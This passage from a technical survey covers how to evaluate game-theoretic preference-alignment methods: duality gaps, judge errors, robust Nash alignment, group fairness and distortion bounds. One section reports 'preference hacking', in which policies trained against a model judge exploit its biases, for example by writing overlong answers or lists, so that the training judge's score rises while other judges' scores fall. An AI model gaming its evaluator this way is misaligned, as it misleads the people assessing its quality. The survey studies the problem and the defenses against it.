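Munos and colleagues compared 14 policies that summarise Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. All of them started from the same supervised model, and most trained against an opponent that blended the current policy with that model. The supervised model's share of the blend was 0% for self-play, between 12.5% and 75% for six versions of Nash-MD, and 100% for a policy trained only to beat the supervised model.

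The table gives all four scores for six of the policies, calculated from the published win rates. The first version of Nash-MD beat all 13 other policies, so it has all the equilibrium weight. Each policy's equilibrium payoff is therefore its win rate against that version.

| Policy | Against the starting model | Mean win rate | Opponents beaten | Lowest win rate | Equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
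| Nash-MD, 12.5% | 0.982 | 0.664 | 13 | 0.530 | 0.500 |
| Nash-MD, 37.5% | 0.987 | 0.622 | 12 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| RLHF | 0.990 | 0.591 | 8 | 0.402 | 0.402 |
| Self-play | 0.983 | 0.585 | 9 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Trained only to beat the starting model | 0.943 | 0.281 | 1 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| Starting model | 0.500 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.018 |

The starting model was too weak an opponent for win rates against it to rank the other policies well. RLHF did best against it, but lost to the first version of Nash-MD 60% of the time. The policy trained only to beat the starting model beat it less often than any other trained policy did. That policy was trained using a learned preference model and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it wasn't directly optimized for PaLM 2's judgments. Still, the result suggests that a policy trained as a best response may be far from one.

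RLHF has a higher mean than self-play but beat fewer opponents. The difference in wins comes from close results such as self-play's 50.1% against another version of Nash-MD. The table also contains a cycle: RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat the average policy from a run that trained against a moving average of past weights, and that policy beat RLHF. Each won by about one percentage point, a margin that would take roughly 10,000 prompts to distinguish from a tie.

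Munos and colleagues warn that the table doesn't prove one method is better, because they didn't tune the methods fully and RLHF used a different learned model.

### Pairwise results for COMAL

COMAL is a training method that solves a regularised preference game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the result with the starting model and six other trained models on AlpacaEval's instructions. They judged responses by averaging the preference probabilities from two Bradley-Terry reward models. The means below exclude each model's comparison with itself, which the published averages count as 50%.

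| Method | Against the starting model | Mean win rate | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMAL | 90.4% | 74.4% | 60.3% |
| Iterative IPO | 94.2% | 69.4% | 39.8% |
| INPO | 92.9% | 65.4% | 35.8% |
| DPO | 92.4% | 46.4% | 21.4% |
| IPO | 93.0% | 45.6% | 20.8% |

COMAL beat every other model at least 60% of the time, but ranking these five by improvement over the starting model would have put it last. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, COMAL again beat all its competitors, winning at least 56.9% of the time, but tied with DPO for the worst result against the starting model.

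The same judge supplied the training preferences, so these results show how well each method optimised for that judge's preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge and a fixed opponent, COMAL led the iterative methods on AlpacaEval with Llama as the base model, at 53.5%, against 51.6% for INPO and 50.6% for iterative IPO. Iterative IPO led on Arena-Hard with Llama, and on both benchmarks with Qwen. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues point out that a fixed opponent doesn't match COMAL's objective. But the judge changed too, so these scores can't show which change made COMAL lose its lead.

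### What beating the whole pool shows

COMAL and the first version of Nash-MD each have a gap of zero within their pools, according to the judges used. Based on the tables, their full gaps could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The gap within a pool can be much smaller than the full gap. In the four-response example, suppose the pool for "Always A" contains "A or B", the even mix of all four responses, and "Always D". "Always A" wins 60%, 60% and 90% of its comparisons with them, so its gap within the pool is 0. Its full gap is 0.4, because C beats it 70% of the time. The even mix gives C a quarter of the time, but "Always A" wins often enough against the other responses to make up for its losses to C.

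Models trained from the same base with the same judge may share weaknesses, so a pool made up only of such models is a weak test. Including models from other developers helps. The evaluator can also reuse the round-robin responses as candidates in the search for a best response. In this example, the search would find C on any prompt where the even mix happened to produce it.

### Objectives with more than two players

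*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* trains a policy against several opponents at once. It defines a policy's payoff as the probability that its response is preferred to the whole group of opposing responses, minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The multiplayer duality gap is the most the policy could gain by switching to another policy while its opponents stay the same:

max_π' J(π', O) − J(π, O),

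where O is the set of opponents and J is the payoff.

The ordinary duality gap measures how badly π does against the opponent that beats it most often, whereas the multiplayer gap measures how much another policy could improve on π against a fixed set of opponents. Without the penalty, if the only opponent always gives D, "Always A" has a multiplayer gap of 0 because it wins 90% of the time and no policy can do better, but its ordinary gap is still 0.4. If the only opponent is a copy of π, the multiplayer gap is half the ordinary one. Reports of a multiplayer gap therefore need to describe the opponents.

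A policy's score also depends on the number of opponents. Under the extension of Bradley-Terry to groups, a response whose reward is log 9 higher than each opponent's beats one opponent 90% of the time, but comes first against two only 82% of the time. Identical policies each score 1/2 when two are compared and 1/3 when three are compared.

The training updates use the mean win rate, which is the average of the pairwise preferences over the opponents. The opponents are often recent checkpoints of the same policy, so they may be nearly identical, and the average may effectively count one opponent several times.

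One version of the method gives each player its own judge. The payoffs then no longer fit a single symmetric game, and the paper offers no guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Each player's gap is measured by its own judge. If all the gaps are small, no player can gain much by changing only its own policy, but a policy with a small gap under its own judge may still lose most of its comparisons under another player's.

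## Errors in the judge and how far they move the score

The judge's errors about what people prefer affect all the measures described so far. How much they matter depends on whether the judge is nearly right on every comparison or only on average.

### When every comparison is nearly right

Suppose the judge's preference probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε on every pair of responses. A win rate is an average of these probabilities, so the judge's errors change it by at most ε. The difference between two policies' win rates against the same opponent can change by up to 2ε, because the judge may overrate one policy and underrate the other. If ε is 0.05, a lead of eight percentage points could come entirely from the judge's errors.

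The duality gap is 2 max_y P(y ≻ π) − 1. Each P(y ≻ π) moves by at most ε, so the largest of them does too, and the gap moves by at most 2ε. The same bound holds for the regularised gap, because its soft maximum can't move further than the probabilities in it and the penalties don't depend on the judge. In the four-response table, a judge that puts C's chance of beating A at 0.65 instead of 0.7 lowers the gap of "Always A" from 0.4 to 0.3. Here ε is 0.05, so the change of 0.1 equals the bound.

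It follows that a Nash policy for the judge's preferences has a true gap of at most 2ε.

Random errors do less harm than errors that favour particular responses, which can change the order of the policies. If the judge reverses each verdict with probability e, every preference probability moves towards 0.5 in the same proportion, and the gap between two policies' scores shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true value. With e = 0.2, a gap of 0.4 becomes 0.24, but the policies keep their order.

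### Why a small average error proves less

Evaluators rarely know the judge's largest error. They can estimate its average error on a sample of pairs, but the search for a best response selects the pairs on which the judge is most wrong.

Suppose the reference policy gives a response E 1% of the time, and all its other responses tie with one another. People prefer any of the others to E 90% of the time, but the judge prefers E 90% of the time. About 2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy contain E and another response, and the judge's error on them is 0.8, so its average error is only 0.016. A policy that never gives E has a true gap of 0, but the gap measured with the judge is 0.8, because any search that finds E will choose it as the best response. New comparisons correct for noise in the scores but not for this error, because the judge repeats it.

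A policy trained to win under this judge exploits the same mistake by always giving E. It scores 90% against the other responses, but people would prefer E only 10% of the time.

An average error does give some protection against opponents that stay close to the data. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, consider all the preference functions that fit the data about as well as the best one does. Suppose that the true function is among them, and that any two of them differ by at most ε on average over pairs from the policy that supplied the data. With no penalty for leaving the reference policy, their method finds a policy that wins at least ½ − 2√(Cε) of its comparisons with any opponent whose responses are at most √C times as likely as in the data. If ε is 0.01 and the opponent at most doubles the probability of any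 response, the guaranteed win rate is only 10%. At two and a half times, it is zero. "Always E" gives E 100 times as often as the reference policy does. (The bound of Hosseini and colleagues grows with coverage for the same reason.)

### When a small error changes the equilibrium

The comparisons in the four-response cycle are far from even, so small errors hardly change the Nash policy. Small errors can change it more when comparisons are near even. In the table below, A's chance of beating B varies and the other comparisons stay the same. The last column shows how "Always C" does against the resulting Nash policy.

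| A beats B | Nash policy | Win rate of "Always C" against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | A 34%, B 34%, C 31% | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | A 49%, B 49%, C 2% | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | B 100% | 0.30 |

The last two rows differ by only 0.02 in one comparison, but that change breaks the cycle. B now beats every other response, so the Nash policy always gives B. A one-point lead is very hard to distinguish from a tie, so a judge could easily get the direction wrong.

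The duality gap changes little when an evaluator error changes the Nash policy. If A truly beats B 51% of the time and the evaluator's Nash policy is "Always B", that policy's true gap is 0.02, which is within the bound. But the win rate of "Always C" against the Nash policy drops by 20 points, and the divergence between the true and estimated Nash policies is infinite in one direction. Scores that depend on which policy is at equilibrium are therefore more sensitive to evaluator error than the gap is.

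### Preference hacking

A policy trained against a model judge learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. If the same judge then scores the policy, the judge's mistakes count as improvements, and the score can rise while scores from other judges do not. Gupta and colleagues call this preference hacking.

Gupta and colleagues trained policies on two tasks. For summarising Reddit posts, the policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and the models that judged it during training had 3 billion. For answering as a helpful assistant, all the models were versions of PaLM with 8 billion parameters. The baselines were DPO, Nash-EMA (Nash learning against a moving average of past weights) and REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that here maximised a Bradley-Terry reward. During training, they measured each policy's win rate against the reference policy with both the judge model used in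 training and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave Gemini each pair in both orders.

The clearest case of hacking was REINFORCE on summarisation. With a weak penalty for leaving the reference policy (0.01 or 0.001), its win rate stayed close to 100% when the training model was the judge but kept falling when Gemini was. Gemini's prompt included an instruction to prefer very short summaries, which may explain some of the fall. Hacking can occur with either a Bradley-Terry reward, as in this case, or a general preference model. Nash-EMA, which used a general preference model, also wrote overlong summaries, and its Gemini score levelled off below those of the methods Gupta and colleagues propose.

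One of those methods, P3O, adds a player that adjusts the preference model to lower the policy's score. A penalty limits how far the adjusted model departs from the original model's predictions on ordinary pairs, so the player mainly changes the predictions that the data support least. On summarisation, P3O reached a higher Gemini score than the baselines and kept it as training continued.

On the assistant task, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA gave answers 40–50% longer than P3O's, and REINFORCE wrote nearly all of its answers as lists. P3O did not beat Nash-EMA head to head, because Gemini, the judge, also favored longer answers. When the researchers told Gemini to favor answers that were helpful but not overly verbose, P3O's win rate against Nash-EMA rose sharply. These models are small and old, but the result is a warning that a second judge may share the first one's bias.

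Assuming the worst about the judge can also be too cautious. In another example from the same work, the first of three responses always beats the second in the data, but nobody has compared either with the third. In the worst case, the third beats both, so the policy with the best guarantee gives the first and third responses half the time each. If the first response actually always beats the third, it beats this policy 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues therefore let the opponent use only responses that the data cover, and the best policy is then to give the first response every time. Evaluators face the same choice, because if they allow the opponent to use a response that nobody has compared with any other, every policy that never gives that response has a worst-case gap of 1.

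### Robust Nash Alignment

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, start from an estimated preference function and protect the policy against every function near it. They measure the distance between two functions by taking the KL divergence between the predicted outcomes of each comparison and adding these up over all pairs of responses to a prompt. A function is allowed if its distance D from the estimate is at most a budget ρ. The aim is to solve

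max_π min_ν min_P' J_τ(π, ν; P'),

where ν is the opponent, P' is any allowed preference function, and J_τ is the regularised payoff under P'. If the true preferences are within the budget, the solution's payoff against any opponent is at least the value of this problem.

By Pinsker's inequality, no single comparison can move by more than √(ρ/2), which is 7 points for ρ = 0.01 and 32 points for ρ = 0.2. All pairs share the budget ρ, so with eight responses (28 pairs), a budget of 0.05 allows a change of up to 16 points in one comparison but only about 3 points in all of them at once. The method therefore handles isolated errors better than a bias that affects many comparisons, such as a preference for long answers. A given change also uses the same amount of the budget whether the comparison has a thousand votes or none.

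For a given policy and preference function, the best opponent has a closed form, as it did for the regularised gap. The remaining task is to find the allowed preference function that makes the policy's payoff lowest. The payoff is concave in those preferences, and minimising a concave function over a convex set is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all such problems. This doesn't prove that this particular problem is hard. The difficulty comes from the opponent's penalty. Without it, some best opponent always gives a single response, so an evaluator with a short list of responses can easily compute the plain worst-case win rate by solving one convex problem per response and taking the lowest result.

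To keep the penalty, Ahmed and colleagues solve a proxy in which exceeding the budget is possible at a price. There are four players. One chooses the policy and another the price γ, both to maximise

J_τ(π, ν; P') + γ · (D − ρ),

while the other two choose the opponent and the preference function to minimise it. In the original problem, the best price may depend on the opponent. The proxy sets the price before the opponent moves, so its value can't exceed the true robust value, apart from a small correction for keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1.

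The proxy may be much too pessimistic, though. Its shortfall is at most ρ times the lowest allowed multiplier, which the proof requires to be at least 1/(4τ). With τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, both used in the experiments, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. Ahmed and colleagues give a further condition that would make the proxy exact, but it has to hold for every pair of policies, and it fails when both players use the reference policy. No comparison then affects the payoff, so the best multiplier is zero, which the proxy doesn't allow.

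The first experiment used 60 artificial games, each with three responses in a cycle. One comparison was nearly even, with a margin of 1.5 to 4 points, and the other two had margins of 25 to 40 points. In these games, the inner problem can be solved exactly. With a budget of 0.2, ordinary Nash training ended about 0.032 below the best possible worst-case payoff, and robust training ended 0.0014 below it. When the training and evaluation budgets matched, robust training did better in all 60 games, by an average of 0.016 for a budget of 0.1, 0.031 for 0.2 and 0.049 for 0.4. But when the evaluation budget was 0.05, the policy trained for a budget of 0.4 did worse in every game than the policy from ordinary training.

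Erasing a 25-point margin takes a budget of about 0.14, so an adversary with a budget of 0.2 or 0.4 can overturn some of the clear preferences as well as the near-even one. Ahmed and colleagues incorrectly say that the adversary can reverse only the near-even comparison.

The second experiment used 8,000 opening sentences from IMDb film reviews, with eight continuations of each. Three simulated groups of annotators, who favoured thorough, concise and balanced writing respectively, supplied the preferences. The researchers sampled 600 preference functions around the groups' average and counted how often the robust policy won at least half its comparisons with the ordinary Nash policy. Across 25 combinations of training and evaluation budgets, it did so under 76.6% to 98.6% of the sampled functions.

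These are shares of preference functions, not of comparisons, so a policy that won 50.1% of comparisons under every function would score 100%. A policy compared with an identical one would also score 100%, because a tie counts as a win. The share fell as the changes to the preferences grew. The same pattern would appear if the robust policy had only a slight advantage under the original preferences and larger random changes obscured it.

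The third experiment is closer to normal training. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with a pairwise preference model called PairRM as the training judge. Three language models that had played no part in training then compared the robust policy's summaries of 1,000 posts with those of a Nash-MD policy. The robust policy's win rates were:

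| Training budget | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The external judges preferred the robust policy in five of the six settings, and the sixth was a statistical tie. This is better evidence than the IMDb result, because the gains carried over to judges from other families. But it doesn't isolate the effect of protecting against wrong preferences, because the robust method also replaced Nash-MD's blended opponent with a separately trained one. A run with the new opponent and a budget of zero would separate the two changes.

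The table also shows roughly how large judge errors can be. At a budget of 0.01, the win rates from DeepSeek and Nemotron differ by 21.6 points on the same summaries. Apart from sampling error, at least one of them must be off by about 11 points or more, whatever people would prefer.

### Disagreement between preference models

If judges disagree where they are likely to be wrong, an evaluator could use disagreement to decide which comparisons people should check. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* tests this with five preference models trained on separate parts of UltraFeedback. A language model supplied the labels and was used to identify errors, so the results don't measure errors in predicting human preferences.

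The average prediction of the five models picked the wrong response in 24.3% of held-out comparisons. The error rate was 8.0% in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 40.6% in the tenth with the most.

The researchers then trained two policies to look for disagreement. The first learns to write a response on which the models will agree, whatever the alternative. The second is given that response and learns to write an alternative that makes the models disagree as much as possible. The table compares the trained policies with the untrained ones they started from. "High disagreement" means more disagreement than in 90% of the untrained policies' pairs.

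| | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with high disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Pairs with high disagreement and a wrong prediction | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| All pairs with a wrong prediction | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of pairs with both high disagreement and a wrong prediction. But the five models often made the same mistake. Only about 13% of the errors on the untrained policies' pairs came with high disagreement, so agreement among similar models is weak evidence that they are right.

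The search may not save much human labour either. Among the trained policies' pairs with high disagreement, 29.7% of predictions were wrong, compared with 34.3% among unselected pairs from the untrained policies. Someone who could label only a fixed number of pairs would have found more errors by checking the untrained policies' pairs at random, although some of those errors may be on near-ties that matter little.

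### Checks an evaluator can run

A judge from a different model family can show whether a gain is specific to the training judge. Scoring several checkpoints with both judges is best, because Gupta and colleagues found that the training judge's score can rise while the other judge's score falls. To measure the duality gap, the evaluator can search for the best response with one judge and measure its win rate with the other. In the earlier example, a second judge without the same fault would show that E loses 90% of the time, so the apparent gap of 0.8 would disappear.

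Only people can reveal a mistake that all the model judges share. The human labels should cover the comparisons used to compute the score, including those involving any best response the search found. Labels on an old dataset can miss responses that training or the search has made common. With 400 human votes on separate prompts, the standard error of the win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an error as large as the one between DeepSeek and Nemotron.

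Swapping the order of the responses exposes position bias. A judge that always picks the first response gives π a win rate of 100% if π always comes first, and 50% if the evaluator averages both orders. Averaging removes the advantage but also hides the bias, so it helps to report how often the swap changes the verdict. Suppose the judge picks the first response regardless of content 30% of the time and is otherwise right. The averaged score then shows a gap of 0.28 when the true gap is 0.4. In their AlpacaEval experiments, Xu and colleagues found that judging both orders with GPT-4-Turbo produced 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive cases than choosing one order at random. Letting the judge declare ties made its position bias worse.

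Controlling for length shows how much of a policy's score comes from writing longer responses. The simplest way is to report the win rate separately for pairs of similar length. If π wins 65% of all comparisons but only 50% of those, its lead comes from pairs whose lengths differ. The judge may still be right, since people may want the extra detail, and the evaluator can check by showing people those pairs. Another quick test is to ask the judge to penalise verbosity, as Gupta and colleagues did.

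Finally, recomputing the scores under perturbed preferences shows whether a conclusion depends on small errors. The human labels can suggest a realistic size for the changes. For the four-response table, suppose that each comparison between different responses may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction:

| Policy | Gap under the original table | Lowest possible gap | Highest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
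| Always A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A or B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| A, B or C | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| A, B, C or D | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.275 |

Errors of this size can't change which policy has the smallest gap ("A, B or C") or the largest ("Always A"), but they can change the order of the other two. If A's chance of beating B is 0.75 instead of 0.7, "A or B" has a larger gap than the even mix of all four. If it is 0.65, the even mix has the larger gap.

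## What a policy at equilibrium can still get wrong

Even with a perfect judge, a duality gap of 0 means only that no opponent wins more than half its comparisons with the policy. The gap doesn't show who likes the policy's responses or how much, and it covers only the case where each user gets a single response. Evaluators who care about user differences, strength of preference, or multiple responses per user have to measure them separately.

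### A majority of 51%

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one short and one long, and 51% of people prefer the short one. A policy that always gives the short answer has a duality gap of 0, because the long answer beats it only 49% of the time. It is also the only Nash policy, so at equilibrium 49% of people never get the answer they prefer.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other by a majority. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, call a method Condorcet consistent if it gives the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Nash learning has this property. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, the Nash policy mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. The mixture then contains at least three responses. If it contained only two, one would beat the other and so win more than half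 its comparisons with the mixture, which no response can do against a Nash policy.

Liu, Long and colleagues argue that a Nash policy is likely to mix several responses. If three people rank n responses at random, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n, and with four people roughly as 1/n. But real rankings aren't random, because people agree that many responses are bad. In the Best-of-Nash experiments, most pools had a Condorcet winner according to the preference model, so the Nash policies for those pools always gave that one response.

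Mixing doesn't guarantee minorities a fair share either. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) derives the Nash policy for three groups with the same rankings as in the Sunday example. If 45% of people rank the outdoors first, 45% a book and 10% television, then by the paper's formula the Nash policy suggests the outdoors 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. The outdoors group gets its favourite eight times as often as the equally large book group.

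### Smith consistency and preference matching

The Smith set extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to preferences with cycles. It is the smallest set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. In the four-response table, it contains A, B and C. A method is Smith consistent if its policy gives only responses from this set.

Shi and colleagues study games in which a win probability p earns a payoff Ψ(p). If Ψ is continuous at ½ and no two responses tie, the game is Smith consistent exactly when

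Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) = 2Ψ(½) for every p, and Ψ(p) < Ψ(½) for every p below ½.

Plain win probabilities and log-odds both meet these conditions. A judge that exaggerates preferences is also harmless in this respect if it gets every majority right and its probabilities for the two orders sum to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee that the probabilities sum to 1.

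Smith consistency is a weaker requirement than a gap of 0. "Always A" gives only responses from the Smith set, but its gap is 0.4. Smith consistency also doesn't help the 49% who prefer the long answer, because a Condorcet winner is always the only member of the Smith set.

Shi and colleagues take preference matching, a criterion for policies that should reflect minority preferences, from earlier work by Xiao and colleagues. The criterion assumes Bradley-Terry and requires π(y) to be proportional to e^r(y). The ratio of the policy's probabilities for any two responses then equals the odds that people prefer the first to the second. In our example, the policy gives the short answer 51% of the time and the long one 49%. Its duality gap is about 0.01, but would be 0.12 with a 70–30 split.

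Shi and colleagues study games in which the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their probabilities under the matching policy, π*, and a response paired with itself earns a constant. They prove that if neither the function nor the constant depends on the number of possible responses, n, no such game always has π* as its only Nash policy. If they can depend on n, one solution is for y to earn −π*(y')/π*(y) against a different response y' and n − 1 against itself. But for a language model, n is extremely large and usually unknown.

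The theorem covers only games without a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Suppose a game has this penalty, with τ equal to 1, Bradley-Terry holds, the payoff is the log-odds of winning, and the reference policy gives every response with equal probability. Each player then maximises average reward minus the penalty, and the solution is exactly the matching policy.

Preference matching makes more sense for a short list of opinions than for all possible texts. Suppose there is one good answer and a million bad ones, and the odds that people prefer any given bad answer to the good one are 1 to 1,000. Together the bad answers get 1,000 times the weight of the good one, so the matching policy gives the good answer only about 0.1% of the time.

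### Separate scores for each group

The evaluator can check whether a policy fails a minority by computing the gap within each group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) defines a policy's exploitability on a group as the best opponent's chance of winning minus its chance of losing, averaged over the group. The opponent must treat all users alike. If the policy also treats all users alike, its exploitability on the whole population equals the duality gap, provided both measures allow the same opponents.

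A policy that always gives the short answer has an exploitability of 0 on the whole population but 1 among people who prefer the long answer, because they would all choose it over the short one.

If the system knows which answer each user prefers, perhaps from account settings, it can give each user that answer. Its exploitability on the whole population is then −0.49, because the best opponent always gives the short answer, which ties for 51% of users and loses for the other 49%.

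Brodkey and colleagues also present GLHF, a training method for overlapping groups. It maintains a policy for each group and answers each user with a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. Each user supplies only one comparison. The guaranteed limit on a group's exploitability is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of users sampled from that group, so small groups get weaker guarantees.

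Small groups are also harder to evaluate. Getting 400 votes from a group that makes up 5% of the population takes a random sample of about 8,000 people, so recruiting from the group directly is cheaper.

### Strength of preference and average satisfaction

A win rate measures how often people prefer a response, not how much they prefer it. A policy can therefore win most comparisons and still do less good overall than its opponent.

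In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this problem with a model in which each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))), so a larger β makes users more likely to choose the response with higher utility. Each user's choices therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model, but the choices of the whole population may not.

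The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as the best allowed policy.

Suppose β is 4. For 16% of users, the long answer has a utility of 1 and the short one 0. For the other 84%, the short answer has a utility of 0.1 and the long one 0. The first group picks the long answer 98% of the time and the second group picks the short one 60% of the time, so the short answer wins 50.6% of comparisons overall. The Nash policy therefore always gives the short answer, for an average utility of 0.084. Always giving the long answer would average 0.16, or 1.9 times as much.

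Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is never more than

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The proof uses the inequality σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Let U(π) be the average utility of π, and let ρ be the allowed policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over users and responses gives

P(π ≻ ρ) − ½ ≤ β(U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(ρ)).

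If π is a Nash policy, it wins at least half its comparisons with ρ, so the left side is at least 0. Therefore U(ρ)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the bound.

Brodkey and colleagues extend the argument to policies near equilibrium. If the duality gap is g, then U(π) is at least 4ℓ · U(ρ) − 2g/β. For β = 4 and g = 0.1, this guarantees 48% of the best average utility, minus 0.05. A small gap is therefore some evidence about average satisfaction, if the model of users is right.

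The table compares this bound with the limits for RLHF when no constraint keeps the policy near the reference policy. In this analysis, DPO is equivalent to RLHF.

| β | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | more than 1.08, at most 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.07 | more than 2.07, at most 4.30 |
| 10 | 5.00 | more than 5.00, at most 25.0 |

For large β, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about β, roughly twice that of Nash learning. If the policy has to stay close to a reference policy, Nash learning keeps the same bound, but Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β. It can even be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not chosen independently.

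The exponential case involves three responses. Most users like the third best and slightly prefer the first to the second, while a tiny minority strongly prefers the second to both others. Nearly all comparisons include the third response, and the second beats it slightly more often than the first does, so the second gets a higher fitted reward than the first. The reference policy almost never gives the third response, so RLHF is effectively limited to the first two, and it favors the second, which most users like less. The example requires training comparisons from a very different distribution than the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match.

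These are worst-case bounds, so they can't tell an evaluator the distortion of a particular policy. Measuring it takes ratings as well as comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people to simulate one comparison per person, then scored the trained policies on ratings held out from training. They repeated the experiment with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 had rated while playing 16 different personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group:

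| Policy | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF, which knows each user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, without training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, Nash learning raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups, and the worst-served group was less satisfied than it would have been with a random choice. Random choice did badly on the second task partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, so the size of GLHF's advantage may differ for other groups.

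Ratings have their own weakness. Averaging them assumes that one person's 0.8 means the same as another's, which no set of comparisons can confirm.

### Several responses to choose from

A system that shows users several responses can satisfy people who disagree. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, score such a system by letting each user pick a favourite from its k responses and comparing that favourite with an opponent's single response. The system's robust alignment is its lowest win rate against any such opponent, with identical responses counted as wins for the system.

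Cai and Zheng prove that the best possible guarantee is k/(k + 1). The proof uses a game with k + 1 players, in which each player gives one response and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. If everyone uses the same policy, each player wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). When that policy is an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching, so the user prefers an opponent's response to all k independent responses from the equilibrium policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

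No policy can guarantee more for all preferences. If every ranking of a very long list of responses is equally common, the opponent can choose a response that the system rarely gives, and the user will prefer it to all k of the system's responses about 1/(k + 1) of the time.

The Nash policy of the ordinary two-player game may gain nothing from extra samples. If it always gives the short answer, so does every sample, and the long answer still wins 49% of the time. A policy that picks either answer by coin flip does much better:

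| k | Best general guarantee | Always the short answer | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 51% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 51% | 96.8% |

The coin flip loses only if all k samples are the answer that the user likes less and the opponent gives the other one. Its win rate exceeds the general guarantee because only two answers are possible. It leads at k = 1 because of the tie rule. If ties counted as half a win, its lowest win rate would be 49.5%, and always giving the short answer would guarantee 50%.

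Training against several opponents may not solve the problem. Cai and Zheng note that the ordinary Nash policy is still an equilibrium if each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others, as in the training updates of *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*. For their own game, they have no general guarantee that self-play converges when k is more than 1.

To measure robust alignment against a given opponent, the evaluator can show each person all k + 1 responses and record how often the opponent's response is the favourite. Pairwise win rates don't determine this frequency. If half of people rank three responses in one order and the rest rank them in reverse, every pair is tied, just as it would be if all six rankings were equally common. But the middle response is nobody's favourite in the first population and is the favourite of a third of people in the second.

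### A first response and its refinement

Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback instead uses a Leader, which gives a response y, and a Follower, which sees y and gives a refinement y'. The Leader's score is P(y ≻ y') and the Follower's is P(y' ≻ y), each with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The Leader therefore learns to give responses that are hard to improve on, and the Follower learns to improve them.

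The Follower has an advantage over the opponent in the duality gap because it sees the response before replying, while that opponent has to choose its policy first. Without penalties, "Always A" and "A, B or C" both get a Leader score of 0.3 in the four-response table, because the Follower can always reply with the response that beats the one it saw. Their duality gaps are 0.4 and 0 respectively, because the gap measures a benefit of mixing that the Leader score doesn't measure.

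The method's advantage is that refinements can find a user's favourite quickly. In the Sunday example with equal groups, the Follower replies to the outdoors with television, to television with a book, and to a book with the outdoors. Pásztor and colleagues compare this with independent samples from the Nash policy:

| Responses seen | Nash policy: chance of including the favourite | Leader and Follower |
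|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 70% | 100% |

They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts from HelpSteer2. The same preference model supplied the training preferences and scored the results. The Leader roughly tied with a Nash-MD policy, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The Follower's refinements beat the Leader's responses 60.5% of the time and the Nash-MD policy's responses 59.4% of the time. When the Nash-MD policy was asked to improve its own responses, its refinements beat the originals only 49.3% of the time.

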